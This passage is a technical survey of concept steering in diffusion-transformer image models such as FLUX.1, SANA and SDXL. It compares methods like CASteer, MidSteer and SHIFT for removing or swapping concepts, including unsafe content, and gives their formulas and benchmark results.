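Newer image models such as FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt have no h-space, because they use a diffusion transformer instead of a U-Net. A diffusion transformer cuts the compressed image into small square patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers. A stack of similar blocks then updates the tokens without changing how many there are or how long each one is. For a 1024×1024 picture, FLUX.1 has 4,096 image tokens of 3,072 numbers each, or about 12.6 million numbers after every block. That is 154 times as many as h-space has in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

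In each block, an attention layer lets the tokens exchange information, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both add their results to the tokens instead of replacing them:

X ← X + R(X)

Here X stands for the tokens and R(X) for everything the block adds. A concept vector can be added at several places within each of dozens of blocks, and the shape of the network doesn't show which is best.

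These models also differ in how the prompt enters the network. PixArt and SANA, another transformer, have cross-attention layers much like those of Stable Diffusion 1.4. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 have no cross-attention layers and instead turn the prompt into text tokens, which are processed alongside the image tokens. Joint attention layers pass information between the two kinds of token.

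### Vectors in the attention heads

*Responsible Text-to-Image Diffusion* (ICML 2026) is the most direct successor to the method of Li and colleagues. Its method also learns concept vectors while keeping the pretrained model frozen. It adds the vectors at the bottleneck in a U-Net and to the attention heads in a transformer. A head is one of several query, key and value calculations that an attention layer runs in parallel, each with its own weights.

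According to *Responsible Text-to-Image Diffusion*, the attention heads that handle text and image together encode concepts in an interpretable and nearly linear way, as the U-Net bottleneck does. In experiments on SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt and FLUX, the concept vectors gave linear control and made the images much fairer while preserving their visual quality.

A little algebra shows how a vector in a head compares with one added to a whole layer. If o_m is the output of head m and W_m the matrix that feeds it back to the tokens, the attention layer's output is

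W_1·o_1 + W_2·o_2 + …

Adding a fixed vector c_m to one head's output changes this sum by W_m·c_m, so it shifts the layer's output by the same amount in every picture. Each head in FLUX.1 outputs 128 numbers per token, so its vector can shift a token of 3,072 numbers in at most 128 independent directions. This limit could reduce side effects if different concepts rely on different heads.

Two papers offer some independent support for that idea. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) measures how sensitive each head in a diffusion transformer is to a concept word, and uses the resulting profile to detect risky content such as nudity. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling et al., 2025) uses linear projections of attention outputs to locate a concept in an image. Its maps were sharper than the usual cross-attention maps and beat 15 other methods at separating objects from their background in ImageNet photographs.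 However, both results are about reading concepts from the network, not changing them.

### Steering only where the concept appears

In models that have cross-attention layers, their outputs are a natural place to steer, because the prompt reaches the image there. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, average activations instead of training a vector. To remove Snoopy, for example, they generate images from 50 pairs of prompts such as "junco" (a small bird) and "junco, with Snoopy", using the same starting noise within each pair. They record the cross-attention outputs, average them over all image patches and prompts, and subtract:

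s = (ō⁺ − ō⁻) / ‖ō⁺ − ō⁻‖

Here ō⁺ is the average with the concept and ō⁻ is the average without it. Each layer has its own unit vector s. Averaging over patches removes all information about position, so a CASteer vector, unlike the CelebA vectors of Li and colleagues, cannot encode a centred face.

To remove the concept, CASteer subtracts more from a patch that shows Snoopy's ear than from a patch of sky. It uses the dot product s·o to estimate how much of the concept is in a patch's output o, and subtracts in proportion:

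o ← o − β·(s·o)·s

A second version leaves a patch alone when the dot product is negative:

o ← o − max(β·(s·o), 0)·s

With s = (1, 0) and β = 1, an output of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), which removes the concept. Gaintseva and colleagues use β = 2 in all their removal experiments, which gives (−3, 2) and pushes the patch past neutral to the opposite side. Without the clipping in the second version, β = 2 would also turn an output of (−1, 2) into (1, 2), so a patch with a negative amount of the concept would end up with a positive amount.

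They tested both versions on the I2P prompts. The first three columns of numbers below count the exposed body parts that NudeNet found when they removed nudity. The last three give the percentage of images that the classifiers flagged when they removed seven kinds of inappropriate content at once:

| Model | Body parts, plain | Not clipped | Clipped | Flagged, plain | Not clipped | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
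| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 12 | 7 | 48.9 | 28.9 | 25.6 |
| SDXL | 282 | 27 | 26 | 42.0 | 27.2 | 26.6 |
| SANA | 91 | 11 | 2 | 46.1 | 40.1 | 30.5 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the clipped version cut the share of flagged images by 48%, compared with about a third for the two safety vectors of Li and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the unsteered model's share of flagged images was 48.9% in one experiment and 41% in the other. Removing nudity also made images match everyday captions somewhat less well, lowering the CLIP score from 31.34 to 30.09, though FID improved slightly.

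SANA matters most here because it is the only transformer of the three. Nudity nearly disappeared from its images, but the broader removal depended heavily on clipping. Without clipping, the share for "hate" rose slightly, from 48.1% to 48.5%. Patches like the (−1, 2) example could be one reason.

Gaintseva and colleagues took the vectors for SDXL and SANA from versions of those models that generate an image in one step, then used the same vectors at all 30 steps of SDXL and all 20 of SANA. So a direction that stays the same throughout denoising can also work outside h-space, at least for removing concepts.

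In SDXL, steering any single cross-attention layer to remove "angry" from a portrait of an angry man had almost no effect. Perhaps the other layers restored the anger, since each of them also takes the prompt as input. Steering most layers removed the anger but could also change the man's identity and the layout of the picture. These observations come from judging the results for one prompt by eye.

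The steering location within the layer also mattered. Gaintseva and colleagues got much weaker removal when they steered keys and values, and about the same result when they steered the outputs of individual heads. Steering anything outside the cross-attention layers produced images unlike those the model normally makes.

They also checked what the vectors contain by replacing the cross-attention outputs with them, so that the image depended on nothing else from the prompt. The vector for "hat" produced only women and girls in hats, even though subtracting "a girl" from "a girl with a hat" should have cancelled the girl.

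The version without clipping takes no extra computation if the vector s is the same at every timestep. Subtracting (s·o)·s from o is the same as multiplying o by the matrix I − ssᵀ, which a developer can merge into the layer's last weight matrix.

### Turning one concept into another

Multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant is called an affine map:

f(h) = A·h + b

Adding a concept vector in h-space is the special case in which A leaves the activations unchanged and b = λc. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) looked for the affine map that achieves a given steering goal while changing the activations as little as possible.

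Removing a concept means bringing the covariance between the activations and the concept's label to zero, so that no linear readout can detect the concept. An earlier method, LEACE, solves this problem. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that CASteer's formula with β = 1 gives the same solution if the activations average zero and vary equally in every direction. Real activations don't satisfy these conditions, so LEACE first rescales them using their measured covariance.

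The new part of MidSteer is replacing one concept with another, such as horses with motorcycles. It requires the new activations to vary with the label "horse" exactly as the old ones varied with the label "motorcycle":

Cov(f(X), Z_horse) = Cov(X, Z_motorcycle)

Let x be an activation after centring and rescaling, and let a and b now be its covariances with the two labels. For a single pair of concepts, the solution simplifies to

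x ← x + (a·x/‖a‖²)·(b − a)

Suppose a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). A horse at (1, 0) then moves to (0, 1) and becomes a motorcycle. A motorcycle at (0, 1) stays where it is, because a·x = 0. CASteer's formula with β = 2 reflects activations across the line halfway between a and b, so it also turns motorcycles into horses.

The same thing happened in SDXL. The first two columns of numbers give the CLIP score for "motorcycle", and the last gives the FID between pictures of cows with and without steering, where lower means less change:

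| Method | Prompts for horses | Prompts for motorcycles | Change to cows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.1 | 70.7 | – |
| CASteer | 69.5 | 52.9 | 42.7 |
| LEACE, adapted for switching | 68.8 | 53.3 | 25.2 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 23.9 |

All three methods turned horses into motorcycles, but only MidSteer left motorcycles as motorcycles. The comparison is a little unfair to CASteer because it uses the formula without clipping. The CASteer paper proposes clipping for this problem, and in the two-dimensional example, clipping leaves the motorcycle unchanged. The smaller change to cows is probably a better argument for MidSteer, since LEACE also changes cows less and both methods account for how activations normally vary.

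MidSteer also worked on a more abstract pair, violence and peace. Steering SDXL from violence to peace at the highest strength lowered the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0, compared with 20.8 for the simpler method. The simpler method scored slightly higher on peace, at 96.5 against 94.0, and changed the pictures less. MidSteer also takes more preparation, because Gaintseva and colleagues estimated the covariance of the activations from 50,000 samples.

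### Steering the text inside FLUX

CASteer cannot be applied to FLUX.1, which has no separate cross-attention layers. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) steers the text tokens instead. In the first 19 blocks of FLUX.1, text and image tokens have separate weights and interact only in joint attention. SHIFT changes the text tokens as they leave each of these blocks, and the change affects the image tokens in the next block.

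Konovalova and colleagues correct the block's output because each block adds to what it receives. The text tokens arrive as X⁻ without the concept and X⁺ with it, and the block adds R⁻ or R⁺ respectively. The goal is X⁺ + R⁺, but correcting only what the block adds gives X⁻ + R⁺. Correcting the output also accounts for the difference between X⁻ and X⁺.

However, this argument covers only one block. If the correction in the first block were perfect, the next block would already receive the right text tokens, and a second full correction would overshoot. The experiments are better evidence for steering the block outputs. With similar suppression of Snoopy, this changed pictures of dogs much less than steering the joint attention outputs did (FID of 37 against 56).

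The vectors are again averaged differences between prompts with and without the concept, but each block has a separate vector for each of the 512 text tokens. Each concept therefore takes about 30 million numbers, 365 times as many as a vector in h-space. Building the vectors doesn't require training the image model. With 20 pairs of prompts, the whole preparation took 8.3 minutes on one graphics card.

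When SHIFT removes a concept, it subtracts α·v from each text token, where v is that token's vector, and then restores the token's original length. The strength α depends on the prompt:

α = γ·c·p/(1 − p)

Here γ is a number that the user sets, and c is the similarity between the CLIP vectors of the prompt and the concept, limited to the range 0 to 0.15. The last factor comes from a linear classifier that estimates the probability p that the concept is still present in the text tokens. The factor is 1 at p = 0.5 and 9 at p = 0.9, and it cannot exceed 20. The shift is nearly zero if the prompt is unrelated to the concept or if the classifier no longer detects the concept. SHIFT also shifts a summary of the prompt that FLUX.1 feeds into every block, but shifting only the summary had little effect on Snoopy.

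On the I2P prompts, SHIFT reduced detections of exposed body parts from 612 to 105 in FLUX.1[schnell], a version that makes a picture in four steps. Most of the remaining detections were feet, armpits, bellies or buttocks, but detections of breasts and genitals fell in the same proportion, from 200 to 34. The best of the weight-based methods, Ablating Concepts, left 342 detections in total. Pictures for everyday captions were almost as good as before, with an FID of 31.91 instead of 31.63. Without the factor c, only 85 detections remained, but the pictures matched everyday captions slightly less well.

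The factor c matters more when the goal is to remove several concepts. Li and colleagues kept only two of their seven safety vectors because adding all seven made images match their prompts less closely. Konovalova and colleagues also add seven, but each has its own c, so a prompt about a fight mostly activates the vector for violence. The share of inappropriate images fell from 40.6% to 14.0%. The CLIP score on everyday captions still dropped from 31.59 to 30.75, while removing only nudity lowered it to 31.50.

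Small objects were harder to remove. At the highest of three steering strengths, people still wore glasses in 52% of images, down from 93%, and hats in 48%, down from 90%.

SHIFT also gives some evidence on how much a model can change before its vectors stop working. In FLUX.1[dev], vectors from FLUX.1[schnell], a faster model distilled from it, worked almost as well as vectors made for FLUX.1[dev] itself. The transferred vectors reduced detections from 605 to 156, compared with 152 for the model's own vectors. The advantage over weight edits was small here, since editing the weights with UCE left 173 detections.

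### Why a fixed vector can have a variable effect

Konovalova and colleagues compute their vectors at the first denoising step and reuse them at all later ones. This worked as well as computing a separate vector for each step, which they take as a sign that the directions are stable. But they cite an analysis of FLUX.1[schnell] in which the text tokens' share of the influence on the image falls from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last, so a vector that points slightly the wrong way at the last step would have little effect on the image.

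Even with constant strength, a vector in the text tokens does not shift every part of the image equally. The output of joint attention at one image position is a mixture,

o = m·ō_text + (1 − m)·ō_image

where m is the share of attention that goes to text, and ō_text and ō_image are the average values that the position receives from each kind of token. Suppose that steering adds the same vector δ to all the text values and raises the match scores of all the text keys by r. For small changes, the output then changes by about

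m·δ + m·(1 − m)·r·(ō_text − ō_image)

Both m and r depend on the position's query, so a patch that doesn't attend to the text doesn't change in this layer. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) derives this kind of decomposition for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and shows that the real effect varies even more. The next block normalises and transforms the text tokens first, so the same added vector generally changes each token's key and value differently.

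### Shifting the encoded prompt

A vector can also shift the encoded prompt and leave the image network alone, as in the experiments with coloured shapes. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, add a vector to the output E(p) of the text encoder:

E(p) ← E(p) + α·d

A language model writes 100 pairs of prompts, such as "a portrait of a sad person" and "a portrait of a happy person". The vector d is the average difference between the encodings of the words that differ, scaled to length 1. Using only those words reduces leakage. When the prompts for age mentioned mostly old men and young women, the age vector also changed gender.

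The language model also chooses which words of the user's prompt to shift. For a smile, it would pick "man" in "a man in a park". In FLUX.1[dev], shifting only the first token barely changed the image, while shifting all tokens changed it much more than necessary. On DreamSim, a measure of how different two images look to people, the distance from the original was 0.06 for the first token, 0.20 for the chosen words and 0.34 for all tokens.

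The vector belongs to the text encoder, so it can work unchanged in any model with the same encoder. Ekin and Gandelsman show examples from the video model Wan2.1. *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions* (2025) learns its vectors instead of averaging, and reports that vectors from the original Stable Diffusion also improved ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion without new training. SDXL needed new vectors because it joins the outputs of two text encoders.

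The method works only if the model can already produce both ends of the scale. FLUX.1 drew five fingers even when prompted for six, so a "six fingers" vector had no six-fingered hands to steer toward.

### Learned and averaged vectors

The methods differ in more than the place where they act:

| Method | Place | Vector | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | U-Net bottleneck | Learned | Constant |
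| *Responsible Text-to-Image Diffusion* | Attention heads, or the bottleneck in U-Nets | Learned | Added vector |
| CASteer | Cross-attention outputs | Averaged | Depends on each image patch |
| MidSteer | Cross-attention outputs | Calculated from covariances | Depends on each image patch |
| SHIFT | Text tokens after each block | Averaged | Depends on the prompt and the text tokens |
| Ekin and Gandelsman | Encoded prompt | Averaged | Constant for the chosen words |

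This makes it hard to tell which difference matters. CASteer removes more inappropriate content than the original h-space vectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but it also acts in a different place, across many layers, and only where it detects the concept. Nobody has compared learned and averaged vectors with everything else equal. Learned vectors may work better for balancing gender or race, where the vector has to add something the prompt leaves open, but most of the tests of averaged vectors here concern removal.

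One experiment with SHIFT compares ways of getting a vector from the same activations. Konovalova and colleagues steered the joint attention outputs of FLUX.1 to remove Snoopy, using the same strength each time. The CLIP score for Snoopy fell from 28.3 to 15.9 with a separate averaged vector for each text token, to 22.8 with one averaged vector for all tokens, and to 23.9 with the direction that a linear classifier uses to detect Snoopy. The direction that best detected Snoopy was slightly worse at removing him than the single averaged vector, but using a separate vector for each token made a far larger difference.

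How well their classifiers detected the concepts also varied between blocks. Averaged over eight concepts, the chance that a classifier scored a prompt with the concept higher than one without it was 0.87 in the third of the 19 blocks, 0.98 in the seventh and 0.88 in the last. Guessing would give 0.5. However, every prompt with a concept had the concept's name added at the end, so a classifier could score well by detecting the extra word.

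### Smooth control outside h-space

Ekin and Gandelsman tested directly whether an edit grows smoothly with the scale. They made six images at evenly spaced scales, which gives five steps. For each step i, they calculated its share p_i of the total change in the concept, according to a model that answers questions about images, and its share q_i of the total visual change. Their score is

MID = ½·Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

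It is 0 if the concept and the image always change in the same proportion. If the image changes evenly but the concept changes in only one step, it is 0.8.

On FLUX.1[dev], the text vectors scored 0.39, about the same as Concept Sliders at 0.41, and the edits were about equally strong. On Qwen-Image-Edit, a newer model for editing images, the edits were much stronger and the score was 0.42. So an averaged vector can give about as much gradual control as a trained weight change.

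A low MID doesn't guarantee a smooth edit. If nothing happens for four steps and then the concept and the image both change at once, the two shares are identical and the score is a perfect 0. The formula also uses only the size of each change, not its sign, so an edit that goes back and forth can score as well as one that only increases. Weak edits also tend to score well. FluxSpace, an earlier method, had the best score (0.33) but was among the least effective at producing the requested change.

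Ekin and Gandelsman also search for a useful range of scales, generating about 14 images per prompt. The search places scales closer together where the image changes quickly. This is useful in practice, but it can make an S-shaped response, like the one Butt and colleagues saw in FLUX.1, look like a steady change.

SHIFT's effect isn't linear in γ either. As γ rose from 0 to 10, 20 and 30, the share of images with glasses fell from 93% to 86%, 79% and 52%, so the last increase removed glasses from more images than the first two combined.

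*Probing-Based Test-Time Steering of Music Diffusion Transformers* trains linear classifiers to recognise instruments, vocals and genres in the activations of Stable Audio Open, a transformer that generates music, and then adds the classifiers' directions during generation. Here too, the measured presence of a concept rose steadily with the scale of the added direction, and steering worked best in the early layers. The same classifiers supplied the directions and measured the result, which makes an increase easier to get, but tests with a separate audio model confirmed that the method could suppress concepts.
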